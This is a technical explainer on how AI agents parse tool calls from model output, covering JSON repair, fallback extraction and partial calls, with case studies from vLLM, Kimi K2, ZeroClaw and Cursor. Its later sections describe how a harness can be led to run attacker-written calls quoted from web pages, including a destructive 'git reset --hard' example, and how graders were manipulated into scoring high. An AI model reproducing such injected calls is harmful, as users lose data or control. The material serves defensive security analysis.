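# Tool-Call Parsing Failures in AI Agents: Fallback Parsing, JSON Repair and Partial Calls as Security Risks

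## How a model's text becomes an action

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can use tools, which are functions that read a file, send an email or run a command on a computer. The model itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software has to recognise a request in the text, work out which function and values it names, and run the function. Tool-call parsing is the recognising and interpreting of that request. It goes wrong when the text is malformed, cut short or ambiguous, and it becomes a security problem when the software guesses what the text means and runs the guessed call.

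### Tokens, JSON and tool declarations

A language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Some tokens mark the structure of the text. *Llama 4*, Meta's guide to that model's prompt format, lists special tokens for the start of the text, the role of each speaker and the end of a turn. Software around the model relies on these markers to parse the output.

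Most tool calls use JSON, a text format for structured data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines it as an internet standard. A JSON object is a set of names and values inside curly brackets, for example `{"path": "notes.txt"}`. Text values, called strings, go in quotation marks, so a quotation mark or backslash inside a string needs a backslash in front of it. A line break must be written as `\n`. Agents routinely put whole programs inside a string, and one missing backslash can end the string in the wrong place.

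An application tells the model about each tool in a declaration. For a tool that reads a file, it might look like this:

```json
{"name": "read_file",
 "description": "Return the text of one file in the project folder",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
                "properties": {"path": {"type": "string"}},
                "required": ["path"],
                "additionalProperties": false}}
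```

The part under `parameters` is the schema, which names the tool's arguments, gives their types and lists which ones are required. The last line forbids arguments that the schema doesn't name. Without it, an object schema accepts undeclared fields (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026, *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*).

A tool call is the model's request to run a declared function with given arguments. The model receives the declaration as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the API inserts the functions into the system message, which holds the conversation's standing instructions, in a syntax the model was trained on. The schema alone therefore does not force the model to follow it. Constrained generation can enforce it by blocking any token that would break the format, but it is not always on. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, has an automatic mode in which the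 model chooses whether to call a tool. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, this mode constrains the arguments only if the application has marked at least one tool as strict. Otherwise the model writes freely and vLLM extracts the calls from the raw text.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise `notes.txt`. The harness, which is the program that runs the agent, sends the request and the tool declaration to the serving stack, the software that runs the model and returns its output through an API. The model then generates something like this, where the words in capitals stand for the model's own markers:

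```
OPENING-TAG
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"}}
CLOSING-TAG END-OF-TURN
```

Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows an output in this form from Hermes 2 Pro, an open model, for a question about the weather in Paris. Other models put much more text around the call. Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* gives an example from gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, in which several sentences of reasoning come before the call and the function's name is outside the JSON, between two markers.

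The tool parser is the code that turns this raw text into a structured call. It looks for the markers, cuts out what lies between them and reads the name and the arguments. The serving stack then returns the result to the harness as data. Abridged, a common form of that response is:

```json
{"tool_calls": [{"id": "call_1",
                 "function": {"name": "read_file",
                              "arguments": "{\"path\": \"notes.txt\"}"}}],
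 "finish_reason": "tool_calls"}
```

The last field is the stop reason, also called the finish reason, which records why generation ended. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, the documentation of a serving framework, shows a full response of this kind. Anthropic describes the harness as essentially a loop around this field. As long as the stop reason indicates a tool call, the harness runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. Any other value, including the one for a response that hit its token limit, ends the loop, and the application has to decide what to do next.

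Before the tool runs, a guard may approve or deny the call. The guard can be a policy program, a filter against data leaks, or a person who clicks a button. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The approved call goes to the executor, the component that runs it. In this example, the executor decodes the arguments, opens `notes.txt` and returns its text. The same standard requires the server that offers the tool to validate all inputs first.

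The harness adds the file's text to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes the summary. If the call had failed, the model might have been able to try again. The Model Context Protocol separates execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format, from protocol errors, such as an unknown tool or a malformed request. Under the specification, clients should pass execution errors back to the model so that it can correct itself. They may also pass on protocol errors, though the model is less likely to recover from those.

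In the structured call, the value of `arguments` is a string containing JSON, which is why its inner quotation marks carry backslashes. The recipient must parse it again, as OpenAI's sample code does just before it calls the function. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out that gateways between providers, the client library, the agent framework, the guard and the executor may all parse or rewrite the same arguments, each possibly with a different JSON library. Their paper examines what happens when the guard and the executor interpret the same call differently.

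Providers differ in how many times they encode a tool call's arguments. Anthropic's API delivers them as a JSON object and OpenAI's as a string. Hugging Face warns that passing the string form to its Transformers library, which expects an object, can cause errors or strange model behaviour. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system of agents for engineering simulations, reports that the model Qwen3-Coder-Next sometimes encoded its arguments twice, so the developers wrote a helper that keeps unwrapping such strings. But some arguments are supposed to be JSON text, such as the contents of a configuration file, and a helper that unwraps whatever looks like JSON would unwrap those too.

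### The same call in three formats

The tags in the example above belong to one family of models. Others write the same request differently:

```
Tagged JSON:   OPENING-TAG {"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"}} CLOSING-TAG
Bare JSON:     {"name": "read_file", "parameters": {"path": "notes.txt"}}
Python style:  [read_file(path="notes.txt")]
```

A single model family can use several tool-call formats. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation describes bare JSON, JSON inside a tag that carries the function's name, and a Python-like syntax for built-in tools. Other formats exist too, and NVIDIA's page lists twenty parser names, most of them tied to particular models. Rémi Louf, who heads the structured-generation company dottxt, explains on the blog The Typical Set that formats vary because developers fix them when they train the model and don't have to follow a shared convention.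 One of his examples, GLM5, wraps each argument's name and value in tags and uses no JSON object.

A parser therefore has to be set up for a specific format. In vLLM, whoever starts the server chooses the parser through a setting. The wrong choice may not produce an error. A parser built for tags will miss a call that has none, and the agent silently loses a step. The difference between `arguments` and `parameters` in the lines above can do more damage. Red Hat describes parsers that look for one label, find the other, and pass on empty or wrong values, so the tool runs with the wrong input.

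If a format has no markers, the parser can recognize a call only by the shape of the text. When a user asks how to call `read_file` and the model answers with an example in bare JSON, that example may be identical to a real call. Meta's instructions for Llama 4 tell the model not to combine text and function calls in one response, but the model can fail to follow them.

### Strict parsing and the ways of guessing

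Strict parsing accepts only text that fits the declared format and returns an error for everything else. Lenient parsing accepts text outside the format by guessing what the model meant. It has two common techniques. JSON repair edits malformed JSON until it parses, for instance by closing a string or a bracket. Fallback extraction searches ordinary model text for something that looks like a tool call when no structured call has arrived. Partial-parse success is a possible outcome of lenience: software accepts an incomplete call as if it were complete. One line of text illustrates each term, with `read_file` as the tool:

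| Term | Text from the model | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Strict parsing | `{"path": "notes.txt",}` | Returns an error, since JSON allows no comma before the closing bracket |
| Lenient parsing | `{'path': 'notes.txt'}` | Treats the single quotation marks as double ones |
| JSON repair | `{"path": "notes.txt"` | Adds the missing bracket, then parses |
| Fallback extraction | `I could open {"path": "notes.txt"} next.` | Takes the object out of the sentence and runs a call |
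| Partial-parse success | `{"path": "notes` | Closes the string and the object, and tries to open `notes` |

Meta's own sample of a Llama 4 call in JSON has a stray comma after each city name, so a strict parser would reject it. The error may have come from the model or from the person who wrote the page. The next section covers why models produce malformed calls and how often.

The JSON standards disagree on whether a parser may accept invalid JSON. Bray's version requires a parser to accept all valid JSON and adds that it "MAY accept non-JSON forms or extensions". TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel standard meant to define the same grammar, states that a conforming processor should not accept anything that isn't valid JSON.

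Real software often combines these behaviours. The agents in *PDE-Agents* must handle Qwen 2.5-Coder models, which put their tool calls in the ordinary text of the reply and leave the structured field empty. The agents' parser makes four attempts in order. It tries to read the whole reply as JSON, then any marked code block, then the first stretch of text in curly brackets, and finally it closes missing brackets and falls back on pattern matching. Each attempt after the first assumes more about the intended call than the one before.

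A single alternative in a search pattern can also make a parser lenient. Hugging Face's pattern for gpt-oss looks for the marker that closes a tool call, but accepts the end of the text instead. A response cut off just before the marker therefore passes as finished if its arguments parse as JSON. By contrast, the parsing function in the *TRL documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's library for training models, treats a malformed call as plain text and extracts no call from it.

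### A wrong call and a wrongly parsed call

The emitted call is the call that the model's text specifies when read according to the tool's stated format. The executed action is what the tool did. An unintended action is an executed action that differs from the emitted call.

This usage follows *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which splits the path of a call into hops. At each hop, one side writes the call out and the other parses it. If *a* is the action that the emitted call denotes and *r*ᵢ is the action that the receiver at hop *i* parses, the path is sound when *r*ᵢ = *a* for every *i*. The fault lies at the first hop where the two differ. The paper takes the emitted call as the standard, rather than what the model or the user wanted, because only then can one separate a change made on the way from a mistake made by the model. It reports such changes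 in all ten harnesses it measured.

The definition is awkward for repaired calls. Malformed text denotes no call under the stated format, so anything that runs after a repair is unintended, even if the repair only removed a comma. It seems more useful to ask what the repair had to supply. Dropping the comma from `{"path": "notes.txt",}` leaves one plausible reading. Closing the string in `{"path": "notes` requires a guess about where the file name ends, and that guess would matter much more if the tool deleted files than if it only read them.

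A wrong call is different from a parsing failure. If the user wants `notes.txt` but the model requests `notes-old.txt` in valid JSON, the parser reads the call correctly and the tool opens the wrong file. Better parsing will not prevent this error, and a better model will not fix a parser that misreads correct text. vLLM makes the same distinction for calls to a function that the application names, where it guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

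Prompt injection also arises in the call the model emits rather than in parsing. In its indirect form, instructions hidden in a web page or document lead the model to make a tool call in which an attacker chose both the tool and the arguments. The result can be far worse than that of a misplaced bracket, but the executor runs the call exactly as the model emitted it.

Unintended actions in the narrower sense can happen by accident, and there may be no error message. For example, a response can reach its token limit in the middle of a path, or a parser can take an argument from the model's reasoning instead of from the call. Red Hat lists the parser error among the common failures.

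They can also come from an adversary who influences the text. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz distinguish attackers by where they can write: in content that a tool returns to the model, in a tool's schema, or in the call itself as it passes through a gateway. An attacker who controls only a web page has the weakest position, since the attacker's characters reach the arguments only if the model copies them, and the model may rewrite or refuse them. This attack takes the same route as prompt injection but targets the parser. Even if the model doesn't try to call a tool, quoting the page in its answer may be enough to trigger a call if the harness searches that answer for anything that looks like one.

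## Why tool calls arrive malformed, and what lenient parsing gains

A failed tool call usually looks like the model's mistake in the log. Yang and colleagues found that judging production failures from the record of calls and results attributes 95.1% of them to the model, although the path between model and tool had caused more than half. Problems can also start before the model writes anything, because software assembles the prompt, and a badly assembled prompt can lead a capable model to write a malformed call or none.

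### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes its weights so that others can run it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the project's blog, describes an engineer's attempt to make the model work as well on vLLM as on Moonshot's own API. The benchmark was K2-Vendor-Verifier, a Moonshot test of 4,000 requests, only some of which need a tool. Moonshot's API returned 1,286 tool calls, all valid under their schemas. vLLM 0.11.0 returned 248, of which 218 were valid. Most of the missing calls came back as ordinary replies.

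The main fault involved the chat template, the program that turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads. A setting called `add_generation_prompt` makes the template end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passes on only settings that the template function declares by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra parameters, so vLLM dropped it without an error. The prompt therefore ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of responding as the assistant. The engineer found this by rendering the prompt outside vLLM and sending the text to a lower-level endpoint, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then declared the setting by name, and the engineer submitted a change to vLLM that lets standard template settings through.

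Another fault corrupted the tool history. When a model calls a tool and writes nothing else, the text of its message is an empty string. vLLM converted that string into a list with one empty item, but Kimi's template could render only strings, so it printed `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` into the prompt just before the model's earlier tool call. Moonshot changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

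The last fault was a parser that was too strict. Kimi gives each call an ID such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser took the function's name from between the dot and the colon. When the model wrote `search:2` instead, the parser had no dot to split on and raised an error, and vLLM discarded the whole call, though its syntax was otherwise correct. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model imitates IDs in the conversation history, which may come from another system. Their API rewrites old IDs into Kimi's format before the model reads them, and they advised other hosts to do the same. Fixing the prompt had already made the odd IDs rarer. The engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser.

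After the fixes, the post's results table lists 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325, while its text gives 971 valid calls and 316 invalid ones. By either count, the number of valid calls had more than quadrupled. The post also reports an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, but this counts all completed requests, whether or not their calls were valid. The share of calls that were invalid had also risen, from 12% to about a quarter. The model sometimes called a tool that appeared in the history but not in the current request, such as an image generator. Moonshot's API prevents this by constraining generation to the declared tools, which vLLM could not yet do.

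The earlier faults had hidden much of this problem because few calls reached validation. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect elsewhere. On one path, 55.1% of the failures appeared only after they had repaired the first hop that changed calls.

A more tolerant ID parser would need to check each name against the list of declared tools. If the request declares a tool named `search`, reading `search:2` as a call to it takes little guesswork. But a parser that accepted any name in that position would also pass on calls to the undeclared image generator.

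The same line of code failed with another model. In *Tool call issue with GLM-4.5-Air*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user running that model behind the coding agent Claude Code posted an error log. The parser for GLM models had tried to split the ID at a dot, but the ID was just the tool's name, `TodoWrite`. A later change to vLLM fixed this.

Moonshot now tests the companies that host its models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the tests measure how consistently a host triggers tool calls and how often the arguments fit the schema, and hosts get early access to new models so that they can find faults before users do. Both measures are needed because a host can do well on the first and still produce many invalid calls. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, the documentation for a tool that runs a version of the test, gives a rough pass mark of 0.73 for agreement with Moonshot's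 API on when to call a tool. That mark is for a different K2 model, but the repaired vLLM setup scored 0.84 on a comparable measure even though about a quarter of its calls were invalid. A few of the historical messages in the test data also contain malformed JSON arguments, which EvalScope cleans up on loading.

### Other causes of malformed calls

A parser that doesn't fit the model can lose every tool call. vLLM's documentation recommends the hermes parser for the Qwen2.5 family, but *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that it extracted no calls from Qwen2.5-Coder models of any size. A community-written parser with a matching chat template extracted 196 out of 200 on a function-calling benchmark. With a mismatched parser, the server may return a normal response with an empty list of tool calls, just as it would if the model hadn't called a tool. Official templates can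 also cause errors. For Mistral models, the recommended template for parallel tool calls raised the error rate from 2% to 42%.

Red Hat adds that a parser written for one call per response may keep the first call and silently drop the others. A model update can also change the format of its calls and break a working parser.

Serving software often strips special tokens from a model's output, and if it does so before the parser runs, the parser can't find the tool call. If the parser doesn't recognise the markers around a call, both the markers and the call end up in the text of the reply. This ended dozens of runs in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents. One model, labelled L14, ran on Ollama, a program for running models locally. In 64 episodes, its last reply contained no structured call, which ended the episode. In 60 of them, the text of that reply was a tool call in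 an XML-like format that Ollama didn't parse. The other four replies were bare JSON arguments with no function name. Yet Ollama parsed the same model's calls normally in 202 of its 277 replies.

Fallback extraction might have rescued some of these episodes. But many calls broke off after the function's name or a single parameter, so the software would have had to run the tool with missing arguments or make them up.

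Double encoding occurs when two programs each convert the arguments to a string:

```
Encoded once:   "{\"path\": \"notes.txt\"}"
Encoded twice:  "\"{\\\"path\\\": \\\"notes.txt\\\"}\""
```

Decoding the second line once yields another string, but the schema requires an object, so a strict parser rejects the call. The model can also add the extra layer of encoding itself. PDE-Agents reports this behavior in Qwen3-Coder-Next. One plausible reason is that the chat template prints the arguments of earlier calls as escaped strings and the model copies that form, much as Kimi K2 copied foreign IDs.

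A proxy that translates between providers' formats adds further conversions. If an application written for OpenAI's API uses an Anthropic model through a proxy, the proxy must turn the argument string of every earlier call into an object, and turn the object in every new call back into a string. It must also translate IDs. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* notes that Mistral models on vLLM require tool-call IDs of exactly nine characters, so a proxy that forwards `call_1` from another system breaks the rule. Yang and colleagues built a tool, INTACT, that finds the first step that changes a call, then either delivers the call in a form that step cannot alter or refuses the call. In a commercial product, it recovered 79.2% of the failures in which a call had changed.

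### How far failure rates depend on the serving stack

Published failure rates for the same models differ widely. *ToolSpec* (2026), a paper on generating tool calls faster, reports that the Llama-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct families follow the required schema more than 99% of the time. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, the recommended parser extracted between 1 and 88 calls out of 100 from Qwen2.5-Instruct models, depending on their size. The parser doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two papers used different tests and some of the unparsed outputs had faulty arguments. The comparison for Kimi K2 is cleaner because both setups ran the same test. Moonshot's API produced no invalid calls, while the unrepaired vLLM setup produced 30 and lost about a thousand others.

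Some reported failures involve no output from the model. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) found that Ollama treats a request with tools in three ways, depending on the model. It may return structured calls, return the calls as text, or reject the request before the model runs, as it did for Phi-3 and Gemma-3. The test harness did not record rejections separately, so a naive analysis would have scored those two models 0% even though they never ran. For models that Ollama accepted, adding a written list of tools to the prompt recovered much of the lost score. Making every model write its calls as text was not a general solution, because it lowered the score of Llama 3.2, which supports structured calls. The serving programs vLLM, llama.cpp and SGLang also handled the same request differently.

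When software tolerates malformed output, very few calls may fail in the end. In *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous electron microscopy, the software looked for JSON in several places in each reply and gave the model three attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed three times in about 7,500 calls, and one of those failures coincided with an error from Google's API. Claude Haiku and Llama 4 Scout never failed. But the count leaves out failed first and second attempts, so we can't tell from it how often the models wrote bad JSON or how much of the success came from retrying.

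Most of these measurements are of models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are a weak guide to malformed-call rates in the strongest models of late 2026. There is better evidence that the serving stack affects these rates than there is for any particular rate.

### What a lenient parser recovers

The clearest comparison of strict and lenient parsing comes from *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026), an experiment on a different subject. It studied models that grade other models' answers, which may contain text meant to manipulate the grader. Gros and Gleave tested whether presenting the answer as the result of a mock tool call protects the grader, since models should give tool results less authority than other messages. They compared five prompt layouts across seven models and three tasks, and found that the mock call often made attacks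 more successful.

As a control, they also had the models rate ordinary answers from 1 to 10, with no attack involved. The standard parser for this task reads a number in double square brackets. Claude Haiku 4.5 often put the word "rating" inside the brackets as well, and the parser then found no score. A permissive parser that accepted both forms read nearly all of the same replies:

| Prompt layout | Strict: replies read | Strict: mean score | Permissive: replies read | Permissive: mean score |
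|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the user's message | 54% | 6.95 | 98% | 7.71 |
| Instructions in the system message | 45% | 6.86 | 98% | 7.76 |
| Instructions in the system message, with a warning | 32% | 7.38 | 98% | 8.06 |
| Answer in a mock tool result | 72% | 7.78 | 96% | 8.03 |
| Answer in a mock tool result, with a warning | 60% | 7.69 | 100% | 7.94 |

The mean score rose in every layout under the permissive parser. The strict parser had not dropped replies at random. Judging by the figures, the ratings it missed in the first layout averaged about 8.6. Strict parsing also exaggerated the effect of the layout. The highest and lowest means differ by 0.92 points under the strict parser and by 0.35 under the permissive one, and the layout with the highest mean changes too.

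The percentages don't carry over to agents, because the experiment parsed ratings rather than tool calls. It does show how much a parser can recover by tolerating small deviations that leave little doubt about the meaning, such as the word "rating" in front of a score.

The standard parser was also too lenient in taking the first bracketed number anywhere in the reply, so an attack could succeed by getting the grader to quote a high score before giving its own. In the first layout, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time. Gros and Gleave then searched for new attacks against a parser that took the last number instead, and the success rate was 1%. False readings also occur without an attacker. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reached its output limit while listing the possible answers. Its reply contained one of the category names,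 so the parser recorded that name as the answer, although the model had not yet chosen one.

The choice of parser can even reverse a ranking of models. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) examined how the number of worked examples in a prompt affects how well models classify text. The original parser failed on 19.5% of replies to prompts with no examples and 76% of replies to prompts with five, because the examples changed how the models phrased their answers. With five examples, parsing failures lowered Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by about 0.53, while the model's real decline was about 0.27. Without a correction, the study would have ranked the model last, although it was the strongest when the prompt had no examples.

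Failure rates also vary by model and by task. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser handled every reply from several models on an easy science test, but failed on 98.7% of replies from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the failure rate was 5.2% on that test and 47.4% on a harder one. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses a strict score as the official result and a lenient score only to separate wrong answers from correct answers in the wrong format.

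### What experimenters do with unreadable answers

In a game or simulation, an experimenter has to decide what happens when a player's answer remains unreadable, and one option is a default action. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Their software cleaned up the JSON and tried up to ten times. If the answer was still unreadable, the software recorded it as cooperation, the behaviour under study. Their main model had no such failures. In a model that did, the default would inflate recorded cooperation, especially in the first round, where formatting errors were most common.

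A default action that looks neutral can also distort the results. In Parekh, McCallum and colleagues' *GPTNT* (2026), two models work together to defuse a bomb in a video game, and any error counts as a decision to wait. In the real-time version the clock keeps running, so a formatting error usually looks like slowness. But some puzzles require the player to wait, so a malformed reply can look like the right move.

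Replacing an unreadable reply with a random action avoids favouring one action, but it still affects the score. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used this fallback in a hide-and-seek game with two possible actions, where each round is worth plus or minus one point. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the software chose at random in 1,184 of 12,000 decisions. An even random choice earns zero on average, whatever the opponent does. Some models did much worse. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, averaged −13.5 points per 50-round match in one role against one opponent. A model losing that heavily scores better on average when its reply is unreadable and a random move replaces it. Xie and colleagues kept the random moves in the scores and described one affected result as the performance of the deployed system, not of the model's correctly parsed actions alone.

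For another model, Qwen3.6, the software allowed a narrow repair. If the JSON was malformed but contained exactly one complete `final_action` field, the software used that field. This happened 24 times in 5,000 decisions, and the software never had to choose a move at random. The repair preserves the model's stated move and can hardly have affected the average score. It doesn't fix the rest of the reply, so the model's predictions about its opponent may still be unusable.

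In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) excluded unreadable rounds of a coordination game from all statistics. Their software asked the model once more before flagging a round, and it never inferred a move from keywords. Exclusion keeps invented moves out of the results, but it avoids bias only if formatting errors are unrelated to the model's decision. In Gros and Gleave's control test the two were related, since the missing ratings were higher than the others.

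A better parser cannot always correct data from an earlier run. When Xie and colleagues found that an old parser had contaminated some of their results for the model Gemma, they declared those results invalid and replayed the matches. Parsing the saved replies again would have recovered the moves Gemma wrote, but its opponents had already responded to the moves the software made instead.

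## Finding tool calls in ordinary text

When a serving stack fails to recognise a tool call, the call usually remains in the reply as ordinary text, where fallback extraction can find it. This recovers real calls, but it can also cause the agent to run a call that the model only quoted, explained or warned against.

Searching the model's text for tool calls used to be the normal way to run an agent. In 2022 and early 2023, model APIs returned only text, so developers told the model to write its next step in a fixed form, such as a line beginning with "Action:", and searched the reply for that pattern. OpenAI added structured function calls to its API in June 2023. *XML Tags May Be More Reliable Than Native Function Calling*, from Roo Code, the maker of a coding agent, still defends the text approach, with the hypothesis that models write XML tags reliably because they saw so many of them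 in training. Most harnesses, though, now search the text only as a backup for models and servers that don't deliver structured calls.

### How the search works

In outline, the four-step search in *PDE-Agents* looks like this:

```
find_call(reply):
    1. parse the whole reply as JSON;              if that works, return it
    2. parse the contents of a marked code block;  if that works, return them
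    3. parse the first {...} in the reply;         if that works, return it
    4. close missing brackets, try pattern matching, return the result
```

Step 1 succeeds only if the reply is nothing but JSON, so there can't be an explanation around the call. Steps 2 and 3 ignore any text around the JSON. Step 3 also takes the first object it finds, which may not be the one the model chose. Suppose the model writes that a `modify_config` call would change the user's settings, writes out that call in full, and then writes a `validate_config` call that it prefers. Step 3 picks `modify_config`. Step 4 can build a call from a fragment.

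Other parsers search for the formats of several model families at once. adk_model's *tool_call_parser.rs*, part of an agent library in the Rust language, first checks whether the reply contains any of six markers, or a JSON code block together with the text `"name"`. If so, it tries the formats of Qwen, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma models in turn, and then a generic "action" tag. DeepSeek's models wrap their calls in an ordinary JSON code block, sometimes followed by an end marker. The parser doesn't require the end marker, so its DeepSeek step amounts to this:

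```
block          = the first JSON code block in the reply
call.name      = block["name"], or else block["function"]
call.arguments = block["arguments"], or else block["parameters"], or else {}
```

A lot of ordinary JSON fits this description. For example, `package.json`, the file that describes a JavaScript project, normally includes the project's name. If a model shows the user such a file in a JSON code block, the parser returns a call to a tool named after the project, with no arguments. The parser never checks the name against the declared tools, so a later component has to reject the call.

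Whether a JSON code block becomes a tool call can depend on where a streamed reply is split. The library's streaming code normally passes the block on as text. But if a piece of the stream ends in `<` or `[`, the code holds back what follows in case a marker is starting, and treats a JSON code block that arrives during that time as a call.

ExAthena, a library for the Elixir language, has a similarly weak trigger. It uses structured calls if there are any, then looks for tagged blocks, and finally tries to parse any text that contains both `"name"` and `"arguments"`. According to its documentation, some weak open-weight models ignore both the structured interface and the tagged format.

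### Using a call and quoting one

A model can write out a call to `run_command` to run a command, but it can also write the same characters when showing a user the format, refusing a request, or comparing two options. Philosophers call this the difference between using an expression and mentioning it. People can usually tell the two apart from context, but a parser that looks only at the characters of the call will treat them the same way.

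Suppose a user asks an agent whether a project's setup script is safe. The model replies as follows, where FENCE stands for the three backticks that mark a code block:

```
Don't run the setup script. Its last step makes this call:
FENCE json
{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "git reset --hard"}}
FENCE
That would discard all your uncommitted changes.
```

adk_model's parser finds a JSON code block and the text `"name"`, so it starts trying formats. The Qwen, Llama and Mistral steps find no markers. The DeepSeek step reads the block and returns two things: the sentence before it, as text, and a call to `run_command`. If the harness has a tool of that name and no guard stops the call, the command discards the user's work. The parser also drops everything after the code block, so the sentence that explains the danger disappears from the reply. The search in PDE-Agents would find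 the same object at its second step.

Ollama had a mild form of this problem. After receiving a tool's result, a model would sometimes mention its earlier call, which Ollama would parse as a new call and return to the application. Ollama's *Streaming responses with tool calling* (2025) gives the example of a model that requests the weather in Sydney, then repeats the call while explaining what it is doing. The old parser returned two calls. Running both would be harmless for a weather request, but repeating a payment or email could do harm.

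The coding agent in the code editor Cursor may have had the same fault. In *Cursor Tool Call Injection Vulnerability*, an undated post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that merely discussing tool-call syntax produced the error "Tool [name] not found", which suggests that Cursor had tried to process an example as a call. The post also describes how an attacker could use this to run commands on a user's computer, but it doesn't demonstrate the attack, and nobody from Cursor confirms the fault in the thread.

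The post proposes an escaping mechanism that would let the model mark a call as an example. Programming languages solve the same problem with backslashes and quotation marks. But the model would have to apply the escape every time it quoted a call, and the parser could still treat any unescaped example as a real call.

### Text copied from a web page or file

The model may also quote a call that someone else wrote. Suppose a troubleshooting page contains a JSON block formatted as a `run_command` call, and a user asks the agent what the page recommends. The harness fetches the page and adds its text to the conversation. The model answers with a passage from the page, including the JSON. The harness finds no structured call in the answer, so it searches the text and finds the block. The call then looks like any other request from the model, although whoever wrote the page chose the tool and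 its arguments.

In ordinary prompt injection, the attacker has to get the model to make a call, but here the model only has to repeat the attacker's text. A model that recognises an attack might set it off by quoting the suspicious passage in a warning to the user. Training a model to refuse malicious instructions therefore doesn't remove this risk unless the model also learns not to reproduce them. The attacker still needs some luck, because the model has to copy the passage closely enough for it to parse, and the tool name has to match one that the harness can run.

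The developers of the open-source agent ZeroClaw removed a search of this kind for this reason. When their parser found no tagged call in a reply, it used to extract any JSON from the text. They replaced that code with a comment warning that emails, files or web pages could contain JSON that mimics a tool call. The commit doesn't cite an attack. It also changes a test in which the model writes "Sure, creating the file now." followed by an untagged call to write a file. To pass, the parser must now find no calls in that reply, where before it had to find one. The reply looks like a real attempt to create a file, so the developers gave up some legitimate calls for safety.

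Requiring a wrapper keeps out JSON that merely happens to resemble a tool call. But an attacker can look up an open-source agent's wrapper format and put it on the page too, and the model can copy the wrapper along with the rest. The further claim in ZeroClaw's comment, that requiring a wrapper "ensures only the LLM's intentional tool calls are executed", is therefore too strong.

Some of ZeroClaw's wrappers are also easy to reproduce. According to *fix(agent): harden glm tool-call parsing and scope PR*, another change to the same parser, ZeroClaw accepts three spellings of the tool-call tag as well as code blocks labelled as tool calls. *07.2 Tool Execution*, a wiki page about the agent, describes an even looser format for GLM models, in which a line such as `shell/command>ls -la` is a complete call. Here `shell` is the tool, `command` is the argument, and `ls -la` is the value. If a parser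 accepts this line, text can still trigger a tool call even when the parser rejects arbitrary JSON.

### Calls taken from a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before their reply, with markers separating the two. A model may draft a tool call in the reasoning and then leave it out of the reply. Serving stacks differ in whether they treat such a call as a real one.

vLLM generally looks for tool calls only in a model's final output, not in its reasoning, according to its developer example *OpenAI Chat Completion Tool Calls With Reasoning*. vLLM's parser for Qwen3 models makes an exception because Qwen3.5 models sometimes start a call without first closing their reasoning. If the closing marker is missing, the parser treats the tool-call tag as the end of the reasoning and passes on everything from the tag onwards as part of the reply. Without this exception, the server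 would lose those calls.

Under the exception, the same output can produce a tool call when streamed but none when parsed as a complete reply. Suppose the model drafts a call while reasoning, rejects it, and then closes its reasoning properly. In a complete reply, the parser finds the closing marker and treats the draft as reasoning. In a streamed reply, it can't determine whether a closing marker will follow, so it passes on the draft as soon as the tag appears. vLLM's newer Qwen3 parser, which handles reasoning and tool calls together, also treats the tag as the end of the reasoning. The tag helps switch on format enforcement too.

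*Fix Qwen3 reasoning tool calls embedded inside think* (ZenoAFfectionate, 2026) goes further. It proposes that vLLM search the reasoning in complete replies, even when the model has closed it, and move any well-formed calls into the reply so that they run. The contributor had seen Qwen3.5-35B lose calls this way, and several users reported the same problem with other Qwen models. One of them wrote that agent loops failed at random. Another tested the change in 20 runs, and the share without errors rose from about 20% to about 40%, but the test had reasoning switched off, so the change rarely applied. The proposal was still open in late May 2026.

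The thread gives good evidence that real calls get lost in reasoning, but it doesn't show how often a model drafts a call there and then rejects it. The tests listed in the proposal cover recovered calls, reasoning that breaks off, and text after the reasoning, but not rejected drafts. An automated review also found that the change put the recovered call before the reply, which made the tool parser discard the reply's text. A user confirmed this on a larger model. If that text explained why the model had decided against the call, the explanation would be lost.

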